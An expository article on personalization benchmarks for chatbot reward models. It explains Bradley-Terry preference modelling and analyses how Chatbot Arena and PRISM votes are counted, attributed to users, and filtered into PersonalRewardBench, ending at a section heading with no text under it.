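# Personalization benchmarks built from crowdsourced chatbot votes, and the filtering of their users

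## How votes on chatbot answers are used to test personalization

A personalization benchmark for chatbots tests whether an AI system can learn what a particular person likes from that person's earlier choices. Researchers usually use choices that people have already made. They show the system some of one user's choices and count how many of the rest it predicts. Most of these choices come from two public collections: Chatbot Arena, a free website where visitors vote on answers from unnamed chatbots, and PRISM, a paid study from late 2023.

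### Preference pairs and reward models

The basic unit of data is the preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one the user preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. (Zuma had left office in 2018, so this choice probably tells us more about the answers than about the person.)

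A reward model generalizes from such pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers people are more likely to prefer. Developers usually make one by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single score, and training the result on many pairs. They can then use the scores to train a chatbot, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

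Scores turn into predictions through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves these chances unchanged. In training, each pair of answers adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible.

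### Why one reward model averages over people who disagree

The formula has no term for the voter, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that everyone who supplies a label has the same underlying preferences. A pooled model, which is trained on all users' votes together without data on who cast them, makes the same assumption. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer a terse answer to a long one and 40 prefer the long one. The best pooled fit gives the terse answer a lead of about 0.4 points, the lead at which the formula yields 60%. The model then predicts that all 100 users will prefer the terse answer. It is wrong about the same 40 people every time, and the formula cannot distinguish their consistent preference from random noise.

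With three or more answers, the averaging can produce a winner that most people would not have picked. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training of this kind ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. For example, if 55 users rank three answers terse, medium-length, long, and 45 rank them medium-length, long, terse, then the terse answer wins 55% of its comparisons on average. The medium-length one wins 72.5%, because everyone prefers it to the long one, which wins 22.5%. The pooled model therefore puts the medium-length answer first, although 55 of the 100 users prefer the terse one. A system that adapted its answers to each user could give all 100 their favorite.

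The proof assumes unlimited data and a model free to give every answer its own score, so real reward models follow the rule only roughly, though they should still tend to follow it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say the rule favors answers that many people find acceptable over answers that fewer people strongly support. They repeat the classic complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how it can also do more serious harm, using an imagined college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training on their pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater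 harm to the students who needed the information.

Pooling votes does little harm on prompts where people largely agree, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it has worked well on such tasks. The case for personalization depends on there being enough prompts where people disagree to matter.

### The personalized task

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Each user u has a private reward function R_u, where R_u(q, a) is the value to that user of answer a to prompt q. Researchers observe R_u only through votes. Each vote consists of a prompt q, two answers a₁ and a₂, and a label y, which is +1 if R_u(q, a₁) is larger than R_u(q, a₂) and −1 if it is smaller. Each user's votes are divided into context votes, which the system is given, and target votes, which it must predict.

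A personalized reward model is an estimate of R_u that the system forms with the help of the context votes, or in some versions from a profile of the user. For each target pair it scores both answers, and the higher score is its prediction. An LLM judge, a language model asked directly which of two answers a person would prefer, can do the same job without producing scores. Either way the measure is

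accuracy = target votes predicted correctly / all target votes

and a coin toss gets 50%.

Ryan and colleagues order each user's conversations by time and use the first 50% as context for learning, the next 20% as context for checking, and the last 30% as the target. For a hypothetical user with ten votes, votes 1 to 5 are for learning, votes 6 and 7 are for checking, and votes 8 to 10 are the test. This user might choose the shorter answer in votes 1, 2, 4 and 5, but a longer one with a worked example in vote 3. A system might infer that the user prefers either short answers or concrete examples. It tries both hypotheses on votes 6 and 7, keeps the better one, and uses it to predict the last three votes. If it predicts two of the three correctly, its accuracy is 67%. Splitting the votes by time prevents the system from using later votes to predict earlier ones, which no deployed system could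 do.

Random guessing would also get at least two of those three votes right half the time. One user's score is therefore nearly meaningless on its own, and accuracy is informative only across the target votes of many users. Papers also divide the votes differently. *One Adapts to Any*, for instance, a 2026 paper on personalized reward models, splits each user's data in half.

*One Adapts to Any* also separates users seen in training from new users. Accuracies from such different set-ups cannot be compared directly.

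The formal definition assumes that every vote exactly reflects R_u, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula allows for chance. If someone would pick the brief answer eight times out of ten when given the same choice repeatedly, even a perfect copy of their reward function would predict only 80% of those votes. The definition also leaves out why a user chose an answer, which could be for its content or its layout. Ryan and colleagues call this difficulty preference attribution and name it, along with the shortage of votes, as one of the two main obstacles to the task.

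### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023. The site supplies no prompts, so a visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can vote at once or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The voting options are either model, "tie" and "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, according to the first paper on the platform, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

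In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked voters to compare answers instead of grading them because they could not hold so many different people to one grading standard. To rank chatbots, they also use the Bradley-Terry formula, but they give one score to each chatbot, whereas a reward model gives one to each answer. This kind of leaderboard can be computed without knowing who cast which vote.

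The data nonetheless make it possible to group votes by person. The release that personalization researchers mostly use is from July 2023 or thereabouts,

 and it covers votes from April to June of that year. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, the announcement by the group behind the site, it contains 33,000 conversations with 20 models from more than 13,000 users. Each record holds the two model names, the full text, the vote, a language tag, moderation tags, the time, and an anonymized user ID. That ID is the voter identifier, the only thread that ties one person's votes together, and for most users it ties together very few. The release has no survey and no profile, so whatever a system learns about a voter must come from the prompts and the votes.

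### How PRISM collected ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The researchers matched samples of 300 people each in the UK and the US to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. The overall sample still leans white, Western and educated.

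Participants first filled in a survey about their background, chatbot use, values and views on how an AI should behave. They then held six conversations, choosing topics within assigned categories: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

Up to four models replied to each opening prompt. The participant rated every reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two alternative replies at each later turn, and the participant rated both. The researchers instructed all models to stay under about 50 words, partly to make the task easier for participants and partly to keep length from driving the ratings. This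 limit also leaves little chance to learn whether a person prefers long or short answers, which can be learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

During data collection, from 22 November to 22 December 2023, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and gave 68,371 ratings, each linked to a pseudonymous ID and a survey profile.

### Turning ratings into pairs

A decisive Chatbot Arena vote is a preference pair, but PRISM's ratings have to be converted into pairs, and researchers do this in different ways. Suppose a participant scores four opening replies 85, 80, 40 and 12. Ryan and colleagues form every possible pair within a turn, then drop pairs whose scores differ by less than 10%, which here removes the pair of 85 and 80 and leaves five of the six. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps only the highest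 and lowest ratings, which leaves one pair, 85 and 12.

PRISM has 27,172 turns. The 8,011 opening turns give at most six pairs each, and the later turns give one each. Forming all pairs therefore gives at most about 67,000 before any are dropped, while pairing only the highest- and lowest-scored replies gives at most about 27,000. The extra pairs are not independent evidence, because all the pairs from an opening turn come from one person's slider ratings of up to four replies on one topic. Pairs from later turns are also harder to judge, because both replies come from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that their scores lie closer together.

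Converting slider scores into pairs helps because people use sliders differently, and one person's 60 may be another's 85. Each pair compares two scores that the same person gave at the same moment, so a generous rater and a harsh one with the same taste produce the same pairs.

### Why answers from 2023 are still in use

Newer systems have long surpassed every model in both collections, but *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) still uses the 2023 Chatbot Arena release, and PRISM remains a standard test for new methods. The age of the answers matters less here than it would for a leaderboard, because these studies examine the person choosing. It still causes a problem, because the models of 2023 differed widely in quality, and when one answer is plainly bad, as in the South African president example, the choice reveals little about the chooser.

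Researchers still use old data mainly because few public datasets link many judgments to one person. *PEARL* (2026), which compares the available collections, finds that PRISM is still the only public one in which the same person rates several answers to the same prompt on a numerical scale and also completes a preference survey. Some collections are larger, such as Community Alignment, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced with 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. It has rich information about its users, but *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that a single model wrote all the answers and that the labels do not rank the answers a user did not choose against each other.

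Many researchers have turned to simulated users instead. PersonalLLM, a widely used test, creates each user by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in random proportions, so it can generate as many votes per user as researchers need. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returned to real participants, bringing back 530 people from the original PRISM study after two years and adding newer judgments to some of the old profiles. When Ryan and colleagues wrote in 2025, academia had no records like those a chatbot company accumulates, which cover one person's reactions over hundreds of conversations.

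## Why so many recorded users came once or came to test the models

Chatbot Arena's data come from a very large number of people, most of whom left only a few votes, which makes them nearly the opposite of a company's long record of one customer. Papers tend to conflate the claim that these users rarely came back with the claim that many came to test the models. Researchers can check the first claim by counting how often users returned, but to check the second they have to guess from the prompts what each user wanted.

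How often users came doesn't show whether they came to test the models. A programmer with a real bug might ask one question, vote and never return, while a frequent voter may have no use for the answers. Chiang and colleagues manually identified 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as asking "hi" 100 times. A user like that could easily pass a benchmark's minimum-vote threshold, the number of preference pairs it requires from each user.

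### How many votes each user left

The 2023 release contains 33,000 votes from 13,383 users, about 2.5 each. Ryan and colleagues kept only users with at least five votes, which left 1,004 users, or 7.5%. Those users cast 10,092 of the votes, about ten each, while the other 12,379 users averaged fewer than two.

Later averages are only a little higher. By January 2024 the site had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, or 2.7 each. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes a public log of 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, or 3.7 each, covering May 2023 to August 2024. Users have more chances to return over a longer period, so this small rise does not mean that they became more loyal.

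A few users cast many of the votes. Chen and colleagues studied whether people had begun to judge the same models more harshly, so many of their figures cover only the 1,260,967 votes on models that did not change. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of those votes, an average of between 55 and 70 each, compared with about 2.5 for each of the rest. Only 6% of identifiers appear over a month or longer, and they cast 29% of the votes.

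None of these sources gives the share of users who voted exactly once, but the 2023 figures set limits on it. If the five-vote minimum removed only the votes of the 12,379 users who fell below it, those users cast 22,908 votes in total. The number of one-time users is smallest, at 1,850, if all the others in this group voted twice, and largest, at 8,869, if they all voted four times. One-time users therefore made up between 14% and 66% of all users in the release. If the number of users falls off smoothly from one vote to four, the share is a little under half. Most users voted fewer than five times, but it may well be false that most voted only once.

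The records also understate how often people visited. In the site's first three months, LMSYS collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 network addresses, considerably more than the release contains. Someone with a single vote in the release may have cast others that LMSYS left out, or come back after June 2023, when the release ends. Many visitors never voted. Chiang and colleagues cite an estimate of more than a million visitors by March 2024, and note that people could also use the site to chat with a model directly, without comparing answers.

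### What a voter identifier identifies

A "user" in these counts is a network address. According to *chatbot_arena_conversations*, the description page of LMSYS's 2023 release, the data came from 13,000 unique IP addresses. An IP address identifies a device, or a whole local network, on the internet. The larger log also has identifiers derived from IP addresses by hashing, which always turns the same address into the same code but makes the address hard to recover.

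Addresses and people do not match one to one. Everyone in an office or a household may share an address, so their votes appear to come from one user. One person can also have several addresses, for example if they vote from both home and work or their internet provider assigns them a new one. Chen and colleagues say the identifier follows "a device or network rather than a person". They list this among their study's limitations and do not estimate how often it causes errors.

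The errors matter more once a benchmark sets a minimum number of votes. Suppose three colleagues behind one office address cast three votes each. None of them has the five votes that Ryan and colleagues require, but their shared identifier has nine, so it stays in. Now suppose one person casts four votes at home and four at work. That person has eight votes, but neither identifier reaches five, so both are excluded. A threshold therefore keeps merged users more readily than split ones, and merged identifiers probably make up a larger share of the benchmark than of the full release. If the colleagues have different tastes, their joint record will be inconsistent, which will lower a personalized reward model's accuracy however well it can learn from one person.

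The 2023 Chatbot Arena release includes user IDs, and Ryan and colleagues grouped votes by those IDs to build the Arena half of their benchmark. *PEARL* is therefore wrong about that release when it states that Chatbot Arena has no persistent user IDs, "so there is no way to personalize". The statement would be fair if it meant only that the IDs are not accounts and that few last long.

A stronger objection is that the best data on returning voters include no text. To test personalization, researchers need the prompts, the answers, the votes, and a way to tell which votes came from the same person. The main public releases compare as follows.

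| Release | Prompts and answers | Votes | Voter identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 release, 33,000 conversations | yes | yes | yes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1 million conversations | yes | no | none listed |
| Log to August 2024, 1.8 million votes | no | yes | yes |
| Later release of 100,000 votes | yes | yes | none listed |

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) collects conversations from Chatbot Arena and from a demonstration site for Vicuna, an open chatbot model. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which analyzes the collection, lists a model name, a language tag, moderation results and a redaction flag for each conversation, but no user. The last row of the table is less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used the 100,000-vote release to study how Chatbot Arena treats different AI companies. It lists the release's prompts,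 dates, categories and language tags. It does not mention voter identifiers, but the study did not need them.

The log to August 2024 contains thousands of identifiers with dozens of votes each, far more than the 2023 release. But it doesn't include the text, so nobody can learn from it what those voters liked about the answers they chose. This helps explain why personalization studies keep using the much smaller 2023 release.

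### Why visitors had little reason to come back

Chatbot Arena's design suits short visits. The site is free and open to anyone. In the voting mode, the platform chooses both models, so a visitor who likes an answer cannot ask for the same model next time. The platform shows the models' names only after the vote. This appeals to people who are curious about which model they preferred, but one or two rounds may satisfy them.

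This explanation is inferred from the site's design, not from a survey of its visitors, but the timing of votes fits it. Around the start of 2024, Chiang and colleagues were receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, with spikes when they added new models or updated the leaderboard. People who come for a new model presumably want to test it.

The site also encouraged people to take part by giving them free access to more than 50 models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Someone who wanted regular help from strong models without paying could have used it every day. Frequent voters may therefore include people with ordinary work to do as well as hobbyists who enjoy comparing models, and we can't determine the proportions from vote counts.

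### What the prompts suggest about motives

Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" eager to try out and evaluate the newest models. They gave this as a limitation of their data, based on judgment rather than measurement. Later papers tend to state it more firmly. Ryan and colleagues write that many users come to test and judge models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* describes the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in general as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models.

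Ryan and colleagues support their claim with the topics found in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The most common was software errors, followed by questions about AI and software. These topics are good evidence that the users were unusually technical, but weak evidence that they were testing the models, because people who ask a chatbot about a software error generally want to fix it.

The smaller topics are just as mixed. The researchers who built LMSYS-Chat-1M sorted opening prompts into 20 groups. According to *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), one group checks whether a model keeps its facts consistent, which is clearly testing. Another asks for SQL, a language for querying databases, which looks more like work. A third is sexual role-play, and the users who requested it presumably wanted the answer for its own sake.

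For personalization, a tester is someone who writes a prompt to find out what a model can do without needing the answer. A prompt's topic is a poor guide to whether its writer is a tester, because one person may ask for a poem about autumn to put in a card while another types the same words to see which model rhymes better. The releases include no question asking users why they came.

In the log to August 2024, about 86% of the votes on unchanging models followed a single prompt, with no further conversation. A user might stop after one prompt because they were only trying the models out, or because the first answer satisfied them. About 9% of the same votes were on prompts marked in the log as recurring very often, which could be stock test questions or greetings. The 9% is not an estimate of the share of testers, because it leaves out everyone who wrote their own test questions.

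Kirk and colleagues surveyed PRISM's participants in the same year as the Arena release, which allows a rough comparison with ordinary chatbot use. Most participants (84%) had used a language model, either directly or inside another product. When asked what for, 49% selected research overviews, 37% professional work, 31% creative writing and 27% programming help. Programming came fourth among these users, while software topics came first and second in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The PRISM ranking counts people who ever use a chatbot for a purpose, and the LMSYS-Chat-1M ranking counts conversations, but a gap this large probably still reflects a real difference between the groups.

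Conversations are also longer in *WildChat*, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their transcripts. They average about 2.5 exchanges, against 1.3 for Chatbot Arena votes up to January 2024. Longer conversations suggest that people were following something up, but some of the difference comes from the Arena site itself, because a visitor who can already see which answer is better has a reason to stop and vote. WildChat's users are not a neutral standard either, as free access attracted an especially wide variety of potentially toxic requests. All these comparisons date from the early years of chatbots, so they suit the 2023 votes reasonably well but are a poor guide to how people use chatbots in 2026.

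The evidence indicates that Chatbot Arena's visitors were more technical than most chatbot users and that some of them were testing the models, but it does not establish how many were.

### Why one-time voters are no problem for a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena exists to rank models, which does not require users to return. Its ranking does not account for who cast each vote, so a newcomer's vote counts as much as a regular's.

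Newcomers are more useful than repeat voters for estimating what people in general prefer. Suppose 60% of people consistently prefer model A to model B, and we want to estimate this percentage from 1,000 votes. If 1,000 randomly chosen people vote once each, the standard error (roughly, the typical size of the mistake) is about 1.5 percentage points. If ten people vote 100 times each, it is about 15 points, because the votes amount to a survey of ten people. Real voters are less consistent, which narrows the gap, but spreading the votes over more people still helps.

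A leaderboard thus gains most from new voters, while a personalized reward model needs many votes from the same person. Arena votes suit the first purpose, but researchers also use them to test personalization. By contrast, Chiang and colleagues list an older collection of human feedback from Anthropic with 338,704 conversations from only 143 people, an average of more than 2,300 each. It would be very useful for studying individual taste if it identified its users, but *PEARL* points out that it does not.

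If the hobbyists who vote have unusual tastes, the ranking will reflect those tastes no matter how many people vote.

### PRISM has enough votes per person but few conversations

It is easy to assume that PRISM has the same shortage of votes, because Ryan and colleagues apply the same five-pair minimum to both collections. It does not. Of the 1,396 PRISM participants they count, 1,294 pass, or 93%, compared with 7.5% on Chatbot Arena. Those who pass have 52,580 pairs, about 41 each. (Ryan and colleagues give 68,371 as the number of pairs before filtering, but that is PRISM's number of rated replies, so subtracting one figure from the other does not show how many pairs the minimum removed.)

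These large numbers come mostly from how researchers form the pairs. One opening prompt can yield up to six pairs, so a PRISM participant whose ratings are far enough apart can pass the five-pair minimum with a single prompt. On Chatbot Arena, each vote comes from a separate conversation. Ryan and colleagues note that an Arena user with 15 preferences may have discussed 15 different things, while a PRISM user will probably have given several preferences on the same topic. The same minimum therefore requires much more variety from Arena users than from PRISM participants.

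PRISM is limited by how few conversations each participant held and by the instructions that shaped them. Participants typically held five or six, all for one paid study. They were asked to complete two of each assigned type, and only two conversations were open to any topic. For the two about personal values, Kirk and colleagues suggested work, religion, family, politics and culture. Participants chose a type before writing each opening prompt. A few did not complete two of each type because they had technical trouble, misunderstood the instructions or lost count, so Kirk and colleagues also released a balanced subset.

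The instructions to discuss values or controversy made sense because the study sought topics on which people differ, and it kept the open conversations as a baseline. As intended, the type of conversation significantly affected what people talked about. But about two-thirds of what PRISM records about a person comes from conversations steered in this way. A system may learn from them how someone likes a chatbot to handle religion or abortion. It may learn much less about how the same person wants a report summarized, although research and work were the participants' most common uses.

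PRISM's participants wrote prompts because a study paid them to, not to find out what the models could do. Even so, many may have had no more need of the answers than testers do. The open conversations come closest to ordinary use, but there are normally only two per person.

Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back for a follow-up study, PRISM-X, and paid them £12 an hour for a session of about 52 minutes. The session used the same three types of conversation and added a fourth, on emotional wellbeing. Unlike Chatbot Arena's releases, the new data show how the same people judge chatbots two years apart. But because participants came back by invitation, the data don't show anyone returning to a chatbot for its help.

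## The case for filtering the crowd's votes, as PersonalRewardBench does

Ryan and colleagues argue that Chatbot Arena's votes are worth using, even though some of its users are testers or cast few votes, if researchers first remove the votes that reveal little about personal taste. They filtered votes from Chatbot Arena and PRISM this way to build a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench. They used it to test SynthesizeMe, their method for turning a user's votes into a written description of that user, called a persona.

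### Why filter the votes instead of discarding them

Votes by real people are expensive to collect. When LMSYS released its 2023 data, it cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for Llama 2, and Meta's data were not public. Public votes that researchers can link to individuals are even rarer. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another personalized reward model, describes such data as exceedingly difficult to collect. It lists Arena and PRISM among the few public datasets with several votes per user on different occasions and enough variety between users.

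A test of personalization can also discard most of its votes, because the only useful ones are those that a system can predict better by knowing who cast them. Suppose a user has 100 target votes. In 80 of them, one answer is plainly better and the user picks it. The other 20 depend on taste. A pooled model, which has no information about the user, gets all of the 80 right and half of the 20, so it scores 90%, while a perfect personalized reward model scores 100%. Without the 80 easy votes, the scores are 50% and 100%, and the pooled model no longer looks nearly perfect. The 50% doesn't, however, measure how often the pooled model would be right in ordinary use.

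The last part of the argument is that researchers can tell from the records alone which votes to remove. They can count a user's votes, read the prompts and compare the answers, so they don't need to contact people who used the site in 2023. Ryan and colleagues filter the votes in three steps.

### Step 1: users with at least five preference pairs

The first filter, the five-pair minimum, removes users who do not have enough votes to supply both context and targets. A user who voted only once cannot be tested, because the system would have nothing to learn from. With five votes, the benchmark's 50/20/30 split gives two or three votes for learning, one for checking and one or two for the test.

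This filter does not depend on what people asked. Ryan and colleagues give "what is the 145th most popular language" as an example of a query it removed. That question has one right answer, so the next filter would probably have removed it anyway. But if the same user had also asked for a poem, this filter would have removed that vote too.

### Step 2: queries on which reasonable people could disagree

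Testers may vote often, so a minimum number of votes doesn't remove them. For the second filter, Ryan and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, written criteria for deciding whether a query and its two answers are "personalizable". The criteria come down to one question: "Could two completely reasonable people disagree on which of these responses is better?"

Creative requests pass the filter, such as a description of a beach in the style of Hemingway, and so do subjective questions, such as which books are best for a software engineer. Many requests for information also pass because people may want different things from the answer. A summary of the Bible could concentrate on theology, history or the story. Technical questions pass if the explanations could differ in style or difficulty, and programming tasks pass if they leave room for different kinds of code. Accepting these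 prompts matters for Chatbot Arena, where so many people asked about software.

Queries fail if they have a single correct answer, or if they ask for an exact translation or for user-supplied text to be reformatted. They also fail if they test a model's ability without reflecting a preference. The examples include a request to add one line of Java code and a question about the etymology of "glibbermood". This last rule is aimed at testers, although GPT-4o-mini can judge only the text, not the user's reason for writing it.

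The filter also checks the two answers, which must differ meaningfully in content, tone, style or depth. A pair fails if one answer is false or nonsensical, if the two differ only in minor wording, or if a model refused for no good reason. For example, a request to summarize Monte Carlo methods in reinforcement learning passes as a query, because summaries can vary in technical depth. But if one summary is wrong, the pair fails, because the vote may show only that the user noticed the mistake.

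The criteria allow some exceptions, so the filter is not meant to remove every vote cast by a tester. A refusal can count as a real difference when reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should answer, as with some ethical dilemmas. Answers to a trick question can also count if they vary enough in tone, depth or creativity.

To see how well GPT-4o-mini applied the criteria, Ryan and colleagues labeled 100 Chatbot Arena examples by hand. They used 20 for training, 30 for development and 50 for testing. The final prompt included 15 worked examples chosen by an automatic search, and accuracy against the hand labels rose from 77% to 83%.

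These percentages rest on very few examples. They may not come from the 50 test examples, because one yes-or-no verdict on each could only give an even percentage. They match 23 and 25 correct out of the 30 development examples, which would make the whole improvement two examples. They would also fit the test set if each example had two verdicts, one on the query and one on the answers. Either way, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the researchers on about one verdict in six. All the hand-labeled examples came from Chatbot Arena, so the check doesn't show how well the filter works on PRISM.

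This filter kept 39% of the pairs that reached it from Chatbot Arena and 51% of those from PRISM. One Chatbot Arena query it removed was "Please sort these numbers: 6, 4, 2, 7, 5, 11, 1". PRISM's rate is surprisingly low for a study that asked people to discuss their values and controversial subjects. This may be partly because one model wrote both replies in PRISM's later turns, and the replies often differed little.

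Ryan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot company could also run this filter on live conversations and ask users to compare two answers only when their choice is likely to reveal a preference.

### Step 3: pairs on which the judges do not all agree

The third filter deals with pairs in which one of the 2023 models gave a plainly bad answer. Some users chose the better answer, as almost anyone would, and others chose the bad one, by accident or to spoil the data. Ryan and colleagues look for both cases by asking five LLM judges, without any information about the user, which answer the user would prefer. The judges are GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B.

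Language models sometimes favor whichever answer they read first, so each judge sees the pair in both orders, making ten judgments per pair in total. About 30,600 pairs reached this step, for roughly 306,000 judgments in all.

Ryan and colleagues describe the surviving pairs as ones with high disagreement among the judges, but their rule removes only pairs on which the judges are unanimous. If the rule counts all ten judgments, a pair survives even when nine of them match the user's choice. One judge that always picks the first answer would be enough to keep a pair in, because its choice changes when the order of the answers does.

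Their wording also leaves some doubt about which unanimous pairs they remove. They exclude cases where "all five models agree (100% accurate)" as too obvious or adversarial. Read literally, "100% accurate" covers only pairs on which every judge matches the user. But every judge contradicts the user on the adversarial votes they want to remove, so they presumably exclude both kinds of pairs.

The judges' later results offer some support for this reading. Without information about the user, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B correctly predict between 54% and 60% of the benchmark's test votes. If the filter had kept the pairs that every judge got wrong and removed those that every judge got right, we would expect lower scores, quite possibly below 50%. The public code does not settle the question, since the README for SALT-NLP's *SynthesizeMe*, the repository released with the paper, describes an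 implementation of the core algorithm and a loader for PRISM data, but no filtering script.

One removed query was "Name films like the video game Factorio". It looks well suited to studying taste, and it passed the second filter, but it failed the third because the judges agreed about the two answers it happened to receive.

### What survives

Ryan and colleagues report these totals, with numbers of users in brackets:

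| After | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| User filter | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Query filter | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Disagreement filter | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

Filtering keeps about 4% of the Chatbot Arena votes, from 1% of the users. It keeps just over half of PRISM's participants, which leaves PRISM with more than twelve times as many pairs as Arena. An average over all the pairs would mostly measure performance on PRISM, so papers report the two halves separately.

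In the first row, PRISM's figure is the number of rated replies, not pairs, and Arena's 33,000 is the number of conversations in the release. Some of the Arena votes must have been ties, which do not produce a preference pair. When Ryan and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-personalized reward model on all the Arena pairs except the test users' target votes, they had only 23,025 training examples. Ties probably account for most of the difference.

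Judging by the numbers of users, Ryan and colleagues also seem to have applied the five-pair minimum again after each step. Otherwise, the query filter would remove a user only if all of their pairs failed. If each Arena pair had an independent 39% chance of passing, a user with five pairs would lose them all about 8% of the time, and users with more pairs would do so less often, but 65% of the users disappeared at that step. The remaining users average 10 or 11 pairs at every stage, as we would expect if anyone who fell below five was removed.

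PRISM's figures are harder to explain with a five-pair minimum. Its participants had about 41 pairs each before the query filter, and about half of all pairs passed, yet 43% of the participants were removed. Those who remain average 5.4 conversations each, close to the 5.7 in the original study. This would make sense if the minimum were five conversations instead of five pairs, because a participant who started with six would be removed after losing two. Ryan and colleagues do not describe such a rule. If they used one, the PRISM users in the benchmark have more varied records than a five-pair minimum would guarantee.

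A smaller inconsistency is the number of PRISM users, which the paper gives as 720 in the introduction and the table of filters but as 723 in the benchmark's summary statistics. The abstract's total of 854 users uses the larger number (131 + 723).

Researchers who want to try different filters may not have to start from the full release. An October 2024 dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, is named chatbot_arena_personalized_1023 and has about 10,100 rows, close to the 10,092 pairs left after the first filter.

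### How the benchmark divides users and votes

PersonalRewardBench first assigns each user to a training, validation or test group, so that a model is tested on users it wasn't trained on. It then applies the 50/20/30 split by time to each user's conversations.

Ryan and colleagues aimed to put 40% of users in the training group, 10% in validation and 50% in the test group. They balanced the groups by number of pairs, so that each would contain both frequent and infrequent voters. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, who reuse the same groups, report how many pairs each one contains:

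| Group | Arena users | Arena context / target pairs | PRISM users | PRISM context / target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 23 | 202 / 103 | 280 | 4,192 / 2,177 |
| Validation | 19 | 155 / 80 | 65 | 973 / 514 |
| Test | 89 | 514 / 284 | 378 | 5,816 / 3,033 |

The targets make up 34% to 36% of the test users' pairs, slightly more than the planned 30%. Rounding probably explains this on Chatbot Arena, where many users have only five to seven votes. On PRISM, keeping each conversation whole may have had a similar effect.

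The Arena test has 284 target votes, or about three per test user, so any method's accuracy on it has a margin of error of around five percentage points. PRISM has about eight target votes per test user.

The Arena groups are also far from the intended proportions. Ryan and colleagues explain that they assigned users to groups after the first filter, and that the later filters changed the percentages slightly. This fits PRISM, where the training group has 39% of the users. On Chatbot Arena, it has only 18%, which is 23 people instead of the 52 that the intended 40% would give. Such a large shortfall would be extremely unlikely if the later filters were equally likely to remove users from each of the three groups, and Ryan and colleagues give no other reason for it.

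A method that learns only from the filtered training group therefore has 305 Arena pairs. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found this too few for one version of their model, so they trained that version on PRISM first.

Researchers can still train on the votes that the filters removed, which strengthens the case for filtering. A vote that is useless for testing personalization can still help a model learn what people generally like. Ryan and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 23,025 Arena examples and 43,532 PRISM examples, most of them outside the final benchmark. They also trained a version that received SynthesizeMe's personas along with the votes, but they could produce personas for only 4,169 of the Arena examples and 25,878 of the PRISM examples because the other users had too little data.

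### Do the surviving votes contain personal information?

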